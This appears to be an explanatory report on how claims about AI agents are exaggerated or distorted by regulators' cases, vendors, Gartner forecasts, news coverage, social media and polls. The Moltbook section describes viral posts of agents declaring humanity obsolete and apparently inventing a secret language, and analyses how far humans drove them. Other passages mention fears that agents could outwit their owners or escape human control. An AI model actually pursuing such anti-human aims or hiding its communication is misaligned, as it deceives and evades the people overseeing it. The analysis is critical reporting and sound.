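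The FTC's case against Air AI is weak evidence of what the company's software could do. The agency accused Air AI of misrepresenting how well its services performed, but most of the detailed allegations concern earnings and refunds, and the FTC's announcements don't describe any test of how well the software handled calls. The case is better evidence of how AI is used to sell business opportunities, where a customer who hopes to replace paid staff may find an implausible profit easier to believe.

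### The SEC's interest in AI claims

The SEC has so far treated exaggerated AI claims as ordinary fraud or misleading advertising. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 over allegations that they did not use AI as they had advertised. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC also accused the former head of the advertising company Kubient of fabricating results for an AI product. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

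In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. He said the main concern was the accuracy of information that matters to investors, according to EconoTimes' summary of the interview, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. Reuters did not identify any company under examination, and an examination is not a finding of wrongdoing.

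Existing guidance on companies' AI claims is fairly loose. In June 2024 SEC staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects. In December 2025 an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI. Neither statement is binding. Requiring companies to define AI would help investors compare claims, but a company could still choose a definition broad enough to cover an ordinary chatbot.

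### Agent washing

Vendors can also exaggerate by rebranding assistants, chatbots or robotic process automation (software that follows a fixed script) as agents without adding substantial new abilities, which Gartner (2025) calls "agent washing". In June 2025, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents were real agent vendors. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is no more than about 6.5%.

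The estimate is useful as a warning but hard to check, because Gartner's announcement does not list the 130 vendors or explain how it decided which ones were real. Being an agent is arguably a matter of degree, as Lassiter and Bent hold, so a different threshold could produce a very different count. The market has also changed a lot since June 2025.

Gartner (2026) has since been more specific about supply chain planning, where software helps companies decide how much to make and where to send it. It says truly autonomous planning would require software to generate plans, choose the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most current products do not do all of this. Their agent features mainly interpret questions, make recommendations and hold conversations. A buyer can ask a vendor which of the steps still needs a person.

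Customers' complaints are evidence of exaggeration, but not necessarily of agent washing, because a disappointing product may be a real agent that makes too many mistakes rather than a renamed chatbot. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 45% of the marketing technology managers with agents in testing or use said that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. In a survey of more than 40 customers by the research company CB Insights, nearly half cited reliability as a problem (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*).

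Manus was a real agent, but its makers exaggerated its abilities when they presented it in March 2025 as a "general AI agent". Users soon found it unreliable. In October 2025 it was the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, but it still failed almost every project.

### Gartner's surveys and forecasts

Interest in AI agents is well ahead of adoption. In Gartner's 2026 survey of technology executives, 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* calls this the most aggressive adoption plan for any emerging technology in the survey. The summary gives no sample size.

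The gap between 17% and 60% does not directly measure hype, because an organisation may have good reasons to delay deploying a useful product. Deploying an agent also does not show that it is autonomous. Most of the deployments were narrow, and Gartner judged that fully autonomous agents were not ready for most business uses.

In June 2025 Gartner also predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. That date is still a year away, and even if the forecast comes true, it won't show whether companies cancel agent projects unusually often, because Gartner did not report how often they cancel other experimental software projects. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024.

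Gartner's predictions that many agent projects will fail and that good ones will play a large role could both be right, but each gives executives a reason to buy advice. Gartner calls itself an "indispensable partner" to executives and to technology providers, so it has customers on both sides of the market. In its press release warning about overstated claims in supply chain software, it also calls itself "the world authority on AI".

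### Whether technologies follow the hype cycle

Gartner's best-known account of hype is a curve that its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995. It plots expectations of a technology over time, in five stages. A "technology trigger" attracts attention, and expectations rise to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when products disappoint, then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity". In 2026 Gartner placed AI agents at the peak.

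Fenn said in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* that the chart began as an "adopter beware" message. It later became an annual product that companies use to time their investments, sometimes investing while others are disappointed. WHYY's *Believe the hype* reported that the full version cost $7,500.

Research on whether technologies follow the curve is mixed. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought that peaks, disappointments and recoveries could be worth studying within other models of how technologies develop. But *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies, which did not include generative AI, followed the general shape.

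These findings do not justify predicting that agents will slump and then recover. The curve has no fixed timescale, so a technology that never recovers can look like one still in the trough. A sample that favours technologies people eventually adopted would also overstate how often technologies recover.

Another problem with applying the curve to agents is that it tracks only expectations. The gap between expectations and evidence can close because people become disappointed or because the technology improves. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months, so an expectation that was inflated at the start could have become more reasonable without anyone lowering it.

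### Warnings of danger as advertising

AI companies also warn the public about their own products, and some critics see these warnings as another form of marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. The warning attracts press coverage, makes the company look responsible and may convince investors that it is ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability can be read this way.

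Defenders of such warnings reply that they are an expensive way to advertise. A company loses sales by withholding a model, and calling a product dangerous may deter customers and prompt governments to intervene. A company that only wanted to make its product look powerful could do so without mentioning danger, as Cognition did with Devin. Inaccurate warnings to investors about business risks could also prompt SEC action.

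How much a company gives up varies a great deal, however. It gives up little by restricting a model if it lacks the computing power to serve more customers, and almost nothing by warning about the distant future. A warning can also be true when the company has a commercial motive for making it, just as agent washing can be real even though Gartner has an interest in selling advice.

An outside evaluator with access to a company's model can test a specific warning, such as a claim that the model can break into a certain kind of computer network without help. A warning that AI may one day escape human control cannot be tested in this way, because it specifies no model, task or date. Even a specific warning may be difficult to check independently, since the company controls access to an unreleased model and to much of the evidence. METR's assessment of Mythos 5, for example, relied partly on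 information from Anthropic.

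## How do news and social media change a claim?

Most people never read the technical report or research paper behind a claim about AI agents. They see a headline or a post instead. A researcher condenses a paper into an abstract, a press officer picks out one finding, an editor writes a headline and a reader shares a screenshot. A striking number is usually kept because it is short. The test conditions, the uncertainty, the date and any help the agent got from people take more words, so they are easy to leave out.

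Even a paper's own abstract can leave out important details. In the abstract of *The Many Morals of AI*, a study of news coverage, Piper and Pearman (2026) describe their material as 12,924 articles about AI. According to their methods section, only 8,924 were mainly about AI, and they chose the other 4,000 for comparison because AI was not a main topic. The error doesn't affect their results, but anyone who quotes that description will repeat it.

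### Whose claims reach the news

Companies were the source of much early reporting on AI. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), a Reuters Institute study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream British outlets. It found that nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and that more of the sources came from industry than from any other group. The study was published four years before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't show what coverage is like in late 2026.

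An article's tone depends heavily on whether its sources have a stake in the product. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. They counted university researchers as having a stake if they were developing the system in question.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
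|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This does not prove that quoting an outsider makes an article more critical, since reporters naturally call the company about a product launch and its critics about a failure. Some journalists also supplied the criticism themselves. In the New York Times, 38% of articles that cited only invested people were still mostly negative, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

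Vicsek and colleagues found little grandiose language, and more articles about AI falling short of earlier promises. The grand claims that did appear were often confined to one or two sentences linked to people in the industry. A screenshot of one such sentence could make a cautious article seem promotional.

Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies and judged the tone of each headline and subheading. They rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. Trade publications were much more favourable (54% positive, 11% negative) than national news outlets (38% positive, 34% negative).

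A third of the 498 articles were about companies' strategy and market position, often their plans and ambitions. Only 27 were about companies that used little or no AI. Readers would have learned much more about what companies hoped to do than about who had tried AI and given up. Vestergaard and colleagues, all journalists, had the impression that most sources were executives and enthusiastic experts, but they did not count the sources.

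North American news is more negative about AI than news in some other regions, but much of its apparent worry about AI reflects its usual style. Piper and Pearman used two language models to label articles published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in China, India and the Middle East. But 41% of the North American outlets' articles on other subjects were negative. These outlets also drew cautionary lessons about AI 15 percentage points more often than outlets in the other regions, and adjusting for the general tone of the articles cut this gap to 5 points.

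How favorably the news media cover AI varies with the outlet, the country and the year. A review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", according to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes more critical coverage in three leading newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. These studies treat AI as one subject, and all but the Danish one end before the industry's "year of agents", so they provide little evidence of how journalists cover agents in particular.

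### Does human-like wording mislead readers?

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (Nguyen and Wischnewski, 2026) examines 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024. Of the 1,631 that were mainly about language models, 144 (9%) described the model in terms of a mind. Such wording was less common than critics of AI coverage imply. They often object to verbs such as "thinks" and "decides", which suggest that a program has a mind. More of the articles, 742 (45%), presented the model as doing something, but these could include harmless sentences such as "ChatGPT wrote the letter".

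Some journalists used human-like wording for language models because they were repeating a company's language or wanted a convenient shorthand, while others used it to attack the product, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". Explicit corrections were rare. About 6% of the sentences with a language model as their subject denied that it could do something human-like, according to a summary of Nguyen and Wischnewski's paper.

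Social media may be less restrained. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how people discuss language models in health across different channels. It reports that wording varied most on TikTok and Reddit, where some descriptions made the models sound very human, and that the research press used the least human-like descriptions. On every channel, most references still treated the models as things.

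An experiment suggests that the verbs alone have little immediate effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, in human-like or neutral wording chosen at random. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

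Before and after reading, the participants answered questions about losing control of AI, replacing human workers, responsibility for harm, safety testing and the effect on society. The wording did not substantially affect how their answers changed. Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views did shift, so the experiment could detect a change of opinion.

Hou and colleagues found that readers reacted in much the same way to two versions of each text that contained the same facts. That is a reason to worry more about articles that omit an agent's success rate than about phrases like "the agent decided." However, the researchers tested only one reading session, and years of reading such phrases could have a larger effect. They also did not ask how often an AI agent succeeds or how much help it needs.

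### From a week of human work to a week alone

METR's time-horizon graph has reached the public without many of its conditions. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists citing it as proof that artificial general intelligence is close, and people worried about safety citing it as evidence of coming disaster. Some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The graph does not measure how many jobs AI can do or how likely AI is to take over.

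Social media posts misread METR's finding early on. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that posts had turned a finding about software tasks into one about tasks in general, a claim METR's paper had not made. None of the posts he had seen considered that the result might not carry over to other tasks.

In February 2026, MIT Technology Review published *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026), which reported that Claude Opus 4.5 might be able to complete tasks that take people about five hours, but that the true figure could be anywhere from two to 20 hours. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph", and the journalist Derek Thompson repeated the remark in his list of myths about the graph.

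Summaries of Huckins's article introduced new errors. One AI-generated summary described METR as part of MIT, apparently because of the magazine's name. AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* described the graph as a bar chart of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve, but it plots models' time horizons against their release dates.

The November 2026 result, a horizon of about a working week, is even easier to distort. The third row below is the headline of Faisal's article about it, and the other rows are invented to show the steps.

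| Wording | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Recent models should succeed about half the time on self-contained technical tasks that METR estimates would take a skilled person a week | Little of importance |
| AI models can complete tasks that take people a week | The success rate, the kind of task and the uncertainty |
| AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work | Also the difference between one self-contained task and a week at a job |
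| AI can work alone for a week | Also the fact that the week is human working time |

The last wording turns a measure of difficulty into a claim about how long a model runs. Sceptics can misread the graph too. A model with a 50% horizon of a week would do much better on shorter tasks of the same kind, so the figure does not mean that it fails half of everything it tries. Longer horizons will be even harder to put into everyday terms because, as METR points out, most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

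### Moltbook, the social network for AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, was a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a lasting identity and a schedule. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. People shared screenshots of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and apparently inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, formerly Tesla's director of AI, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

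The screenshots left out the agents' owners. Each agent had a file describing its personality, and its owner could tell it at any time what to post. Moltbook also supplied an instruction file that suggested topics, including "start a discussion about AI/agent life". An agent that wrote about being an AI may just have been following instructions.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how investigators soon found more human involvement. The security company Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database unsecured, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots were either linked to human marketing accounts or showed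 posts that did not exist on the site.

#### How Li inferred human involvement

Li tried to estimate how many agents were acting on their own, using the times of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to check the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap.

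Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours. Both average four hours, but the first scores about 0.2 and the second about 1.5. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as influenced by humans and the rest as mixed.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for a score, so the other 82% could not be scored. Of the 9,838, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed.

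The method is ingenious, but irregular timing is an uncertain sign of a human. An agent that wakes every four hours and has a one-in-four chance of posting each time would score about 0.87 with nobody prompting it, so Li would class it as mixed. To count as autonomous, it would need a chance above three in four. An owner who wrote every post could also make the account look autonomous by scheduling the posts evenly.

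Moltbook's shutdown for about 44 hours after the security breach also complicates the scores. If that outage counts as a gap between posts, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours for the fortnight would score about 1.0, on the border of the human-influenced class.

Li uses the same shutdown as the main check on the method. Every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, so Li expected the agents with attentive owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Elsewhere, however, the paper contradicts this account by attributing a burst of regular posting after the restart to autonomous agents that came back before the human operators did. Li also had no set of posts of known origin, and neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the classes based on timing.

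#### Where the viral stories came from

Li traced six viral themes to the first agent that posted about each, and none of those agents was clearly autonomous. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion began with agents that posted irregularly, and the anti-human manifestos began with an agent whose posting pattern was mixed. Li could not classify the first agents to claim a secret language or to write about "my human", though Moltbook's instruction file contained the phrase "your human".

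This is not conclusive, because only four of the first posters had a usable score and autonomous agents were a small minority. If the four had been picked at random from the scored agents, there would have been about an even chance that none was autonomous.

Li also points out that anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, and takes this as strong evidence that people had been sustaining the theme. But "my human" posts also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, and Li attributes those to the site's suggestions. The anti-human posts may also have declined because the joke went out of fashion. Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven" is plausible but stronger than this evidence supports.

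There is evidence against the original claims even without the timing method. People could post as agents, and some of the screenshots were false. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Nobody who shared a screenshot could have known whether an agent had acted spontaneously.

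Many agents probably posted without a person prompting each message, but they didn't form much of a society. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that taking part changed the agents little, and that none gained lasting influence over the others.

Nobody has established who or what wrote most of the posts, or how the talk of a secret language began. The Network Contagion Research Institute studied about 47,000 early posts and judged the division between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". Even a post that no human prompted would be poor evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from text in which people have long imagined conscious machines.

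### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

Claims that AI does not work lose their qualifications in the same way. In August 2025, a Fortune newsletter, *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), carried the headline that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies "are failing". Three days later, Fortune (2025) described how stock-market traders had taken the MIT report as an indictment of AI as a whole, though its findings were not quite that broad.

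The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. Its summary states that 95% of *organisations* "are getting zero return" from generative AI. Another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), states that 5% of "integrated" *pilots* are extracting millions in value, while the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune's article described the successful 5% as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration".

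These are different standards. A pilot that saves a company $100,000 a year has a return above zero, but it doesn't earn millions and may add nothing to revenue. "No measurable effect" could also mean that the company never measured the effect.

Accounts of the sample differ too. Cambria Private Capital's *Crossing the GenAI Divide* mentions 300 public AI initiatives and interviews with 52 organisations. Fortune's version, which beSpacific's *MIT report* reproduces, lists 150 interviews with leaders, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public deployments. Both accounts include publicly announced projects, which are not a random sample of corporate pilots, and an outsider can rarely tell from an announcement how a project affected profits.

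The 95% is also hard to derive from the report's own numbers, as Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) argues. The closest thing to a failure rate is in a chart of AI tools built for specific tasks, which shows that 20% of organisations reached the pilot stage and 5% reached production. By those figures, one in four organisations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. General tools such as ChatGPT did better, with 80% of organisations exploring them and 40% deploying them. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, said that MIT NANDA should release its full data or retract the report.

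The same survey can support opposite headlines, depending on which measure a reporter chooses. Vestergaard and colleagues cite a survey by the Danish business organisation Dansk Erhverv, in which 73% of the members using AI said it had made them more efficient, but only 27% said it had directly improved revenue or earnings. A reporter could defend either "most firms benefit from AI" or "most firms earn nothing from AI" as a headline.

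The 95% figure is not a sound estimate of how often pilots fail. It is even weaker evidence about autonomous agents, because the report covered generative AI of all kinds. This doesn't show that most pilots succeeded, and many companies probably did get little from generative AI in early 2025, when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

### Correct figures that go out of date

A sound result can become misleading when it is out of date, even if it is quoted accurately. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025 and had reached 15.8% by July 2026. A writer who still gives 2.5% as the current figure understates the best measured performance by a factor of about six.

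The old figure is easy to keep citing because it appears in the paper that introduced the index, while the Center for AI Safety published the later scores separately under another title. It is also more dramatic support for the argument that agents are overrated. The claim that "agents fail at 97.5% of jobs" is both outdated and too broad, because the index covers only selected freelance projects.

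A recently published study can rest on old evidence. Vicsek and colleagues' study of American newspapers came out in January 2026, but the newest articles it covers are from June 2022, before ChatGPT. Citing it as "a 2026 study" of AI coverage would be accurate but would mislead most readers about how recent the coverage is. A dated result, such as "In October 2025, the best of six agents completed 2.5% of 240 freelance projects", remains true however much agents improve, but the undated version, "AI agents can do 2.5% of freelance work", was out of date within nine months.

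## How does the public judge what AI can do?

Pollsters often ask people whether they like or fear AI, but less often what they think it can do. The answers are easy to confuse. Someone might believe that an AI agent could book a holiday without a mistake, worry about what that means for travel agents, and still refuse to give the AI agent a credit card number. A performance test could disprove only the belief about the booking.

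### What Americans think AI can do today

For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024, using a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, they also surveyed 1,013 people in the US who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so some of these experts probably do not build AI systems.

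In one set of questions, Pew asked both groups to think about AI "today" and say whether it would do various jobs better than, worse than or about as well as the people who do them for a living. The table shows some of the answers, along with predictions and feelings from the same surveys.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI today would drive people around better than professionals | 19% | 51% |
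| AI today would write songs better than professionals | 14% | 16% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive within 20 years | 17% | 74% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years | 33% | 62% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |

Few members of the public thought AI would outperform professionals at any task on the list. The shares ranged from 10% for parole decisions to 26% for medical diagnosis. Yet almost two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. These beliefs are compatible because the jobs question covered the next 20 years, and an employer may replace a good worker with software that is worse but much cheaper.

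The disagreement between the public and the experts does not show that the public was wrong, because expert opinions are not measurements either. The answers also date from 2024, before OpenAI released Operator, so they provide very little evidence about agents.

A more recent poll found higher estimates, though its questions were different. YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 US adult citizens in July 2026 to compare AI with humans at answering three kinds of question:

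| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

In each row, more than a third of respondents chose neither answer. YouGov drew its respondents from an opt-in panel, so its poll is not directly comparable with Pew's.

Americans were most confident in AI's command of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues' results partly support that confidence, since GPT-5 did well on general knowledge but not at avoiding fabricated answers. Respondents could reasonably answer "better" or "worse" depending on whether they were thinking of how much an AI can recall or how often it makes things up.

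These percentages are shares of people, not tasks, so Pew's 26% can't be compared directly with a benchmark score. If every American believed that AI made the better diagnosis in 40% of cases and a doctor did in the other 60%, they might all tell a pollster that AI was worse, and the poll would record 0% for "better".

"Better than humans" also depends on which humans the respondent has in mind. YouGov compared AI with humans in general and Pew compared it with professionals, so the same respondent could answer "better" to YouGov and "worse" to Pew without contradiction. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes the same problem in research, where claims of "human-level" performance vary with the benchmark and the sample of people who took it. It proposes rating tasks by how many people could do them. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person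 in B⁵ does at level 5, where B is estimated from human test results. If B were 10, level 5 would mean one person in 100,000.

### General intelligence and independent thought

The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds, has asked Americans when they expect more advanced AI. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey began in 2021, and a supplement in mid-2023 covered 1,099 US adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed three waves, with 3,500 responses in total, in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* In 2023, the median forecasts were two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five years for sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings or experiences.

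The forecast for AGI in the Sentience Institute's survey pointed to 2025, which was too soon under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. AGI already existed at the time of the survey under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's looser definition. Many respondents probably had neither definition in mind.

Pew asked a vaguer question, whether AI will be able to think on its own. *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, a chapter of Pew Research Center's 2025 report, reports that 40% of US adults expected this within 20 years, while 48% of the experts thought it unlikely. The public was also more likely than the experts to expect AI to cause major harm to humans (35% against 20%). So the public expected less than the experts from AI as a tool but more from AI as an independent actor, and neither "hyped" nor "sceptical" describes its view well.

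In an earlier poll, YouGov asked which tasks AI would do better than trained professionals within a decade. Creating software was among the higher answers, at 43%, and 41% chose designing buildings. Only 16% expected AI to be better at therapy, and 12% at caring for children or elderly people. This ranking fits the evidence on agents fairly well, since agents are strongest at software.

### Polls about agents mostly measure worry

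Few Americans think of agents first when they think of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction and fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents. Many more may have heard of agents, since Pew asked only for their first answer. But a respondent who rates "AI" is probably rating something that answers questions rather than something that works through a long task.

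Pollsters also have a practical reason to avoid asking about AI agents. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's AI surveys, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that she keeps jargon out of survey questions because many respondents would find it hard to understand. "AI agent" is jargon to most people, and a question that explained the term would need several sentences.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the term "autonomous AI agents" in a question about AI harming humanity. Of those asked, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do this, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

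Neither result shows how capable people think agents are. Someone may fear an agent because it could outwit its owner or because it could delete the company's files by mistake. These fears come from opposite estimates of its ability, but both count as worry about autonomous AI. Quinnipiac also made people choose between two dangers, so some of the 52% may be very worried about agents too.

Worry has not followed measured capability over time either. In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026). But the share had barely changed since August 2024, when it was 51%, even though agents improved greatly over that period.

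Poll questions about the speed of AI development mix what people believe about the pace with whether they approve of it, so a person can answer "too fast" while badly underestimating how fast AI is advancing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans chose "too fast" and 27% "about right" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 19% thought the pace was about right, because 16% chose "not sure".

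People may also disapprove of a use of AI even if they think AI is capable of it. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US adult citizens in April, asked what AI should be allowed to do. 18% would let it give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans, and 59% would not. Those opposed may doubt that AI is accurate enough, or they may want a doctor to be responsible when the diagnosis is wrong, an objection that better test scores would not address.

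### Inferring too much from one success

People rarely see a representative sample of an AI's work. They see a few answers and guess how it would do on other tasks, much as an employer infers from a good interview that a candidate will do the job well. This works reasonably well with people because their abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve a hard calculus problem can nearly always add up a restaurant bill. A language model's abilities may not go together this way.

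For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people who had seen one question answered correctly or incorrectly revised their guesses about another. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench. People generalised so consistently that a computer program could predict their guesses from the text of the questions.

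The researchers then checked how language models performed on the questions people would choose to use them for. When mistakes did serious harm, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones. An invented example shows how. Suppose a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, so people use a model only on questions they feel sure it will get right. With an older model they feel sure about 100 questions, and it gets 95 right, for a net benefit of 95 − 9 × 5 = 50. A newer model is better over the whole benchmark, but its impressive answers mislead people into feeling sure about a different 100 questions. It gets 88 of those right, for a net benefit of 88 − 9 × 12 = −20.

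GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models may match people's expectations better or worse. The experiment also used short test questions, so it does not show how people judge an agent after watching it complete a long task.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people judge an AI by how hard a task would be for a human. In their laboratory experiments, participants took success on a task that people find hard as strong evidence that the AI was good overall, and failure on a task that people find easy as strong evidence that it was bad. This habit can therefore produce hype or underestimation, depending on which example a person sees first. A company that films its agent building a website takes advantage of this habit, whether or not it means to.

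### Trusting answers that sound right

A fluent explanation can persuade someone who has no way to check the answer. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

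The researchers then rewrote the explanations so that the confidence each one expressed matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. People's estimates moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This remedy depends on the model's confidence being informative, which is doubtful for agents given the weak self-knowledge that Rabanser and colleagues found. An agent's closing report on its own work resembles the long explanations in the experiment, so a detailed, confident report probably raises trust in the same way. But the participants were judging single answers, while an agent's user can often open the finished file and check it.

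### Names and voices

Companies also give agents human names, voices and job titles, which may lead people to assume the software has intentions or an employee's judgement. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that replied either in text alone or in text with speech. People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. Replies that used "I" instead of "the system" also raised the accuracy ratings, but in only one of the contexts tested.

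So a voice can raise trust even when the quality of the information stays the same. Hou and colleagues found that human-like verbs in an article had little effect on readers' views of AI. The two findings are compatible because hearing a system speak is different from reading about one. Neither experiment tested whether a name such as Devin or Luna makes people expect an agent to notice when an assignment is a bad idea.

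### Literacy and enthusiasm

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used data from several countries and six further studies to show that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. They argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that appears to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. This well-known result seems to support the idea that people overestimate AI because they know little about it.

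People can be receptive to AI without overestimating it, however. Tully and colleagues tested whether people with lower AI literacy were more receptive because they thought AI was more capable, and found that this did not explain the difference. A person can be enchanted by a program that writes poems and still think it a worse poet than a human. The study helps to explain who is drawn to AI products, but it is weak evidence about who believes exaggerated claims about them.

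In YouGov's July poll, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to say that AI was better than humans at all three kinds of question. Using AI may have shown them what it can do, or they may use it because they already thought highly of it. The poll cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether heavy users' higher estimates were more accurate.

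### Why people also underestimate AI

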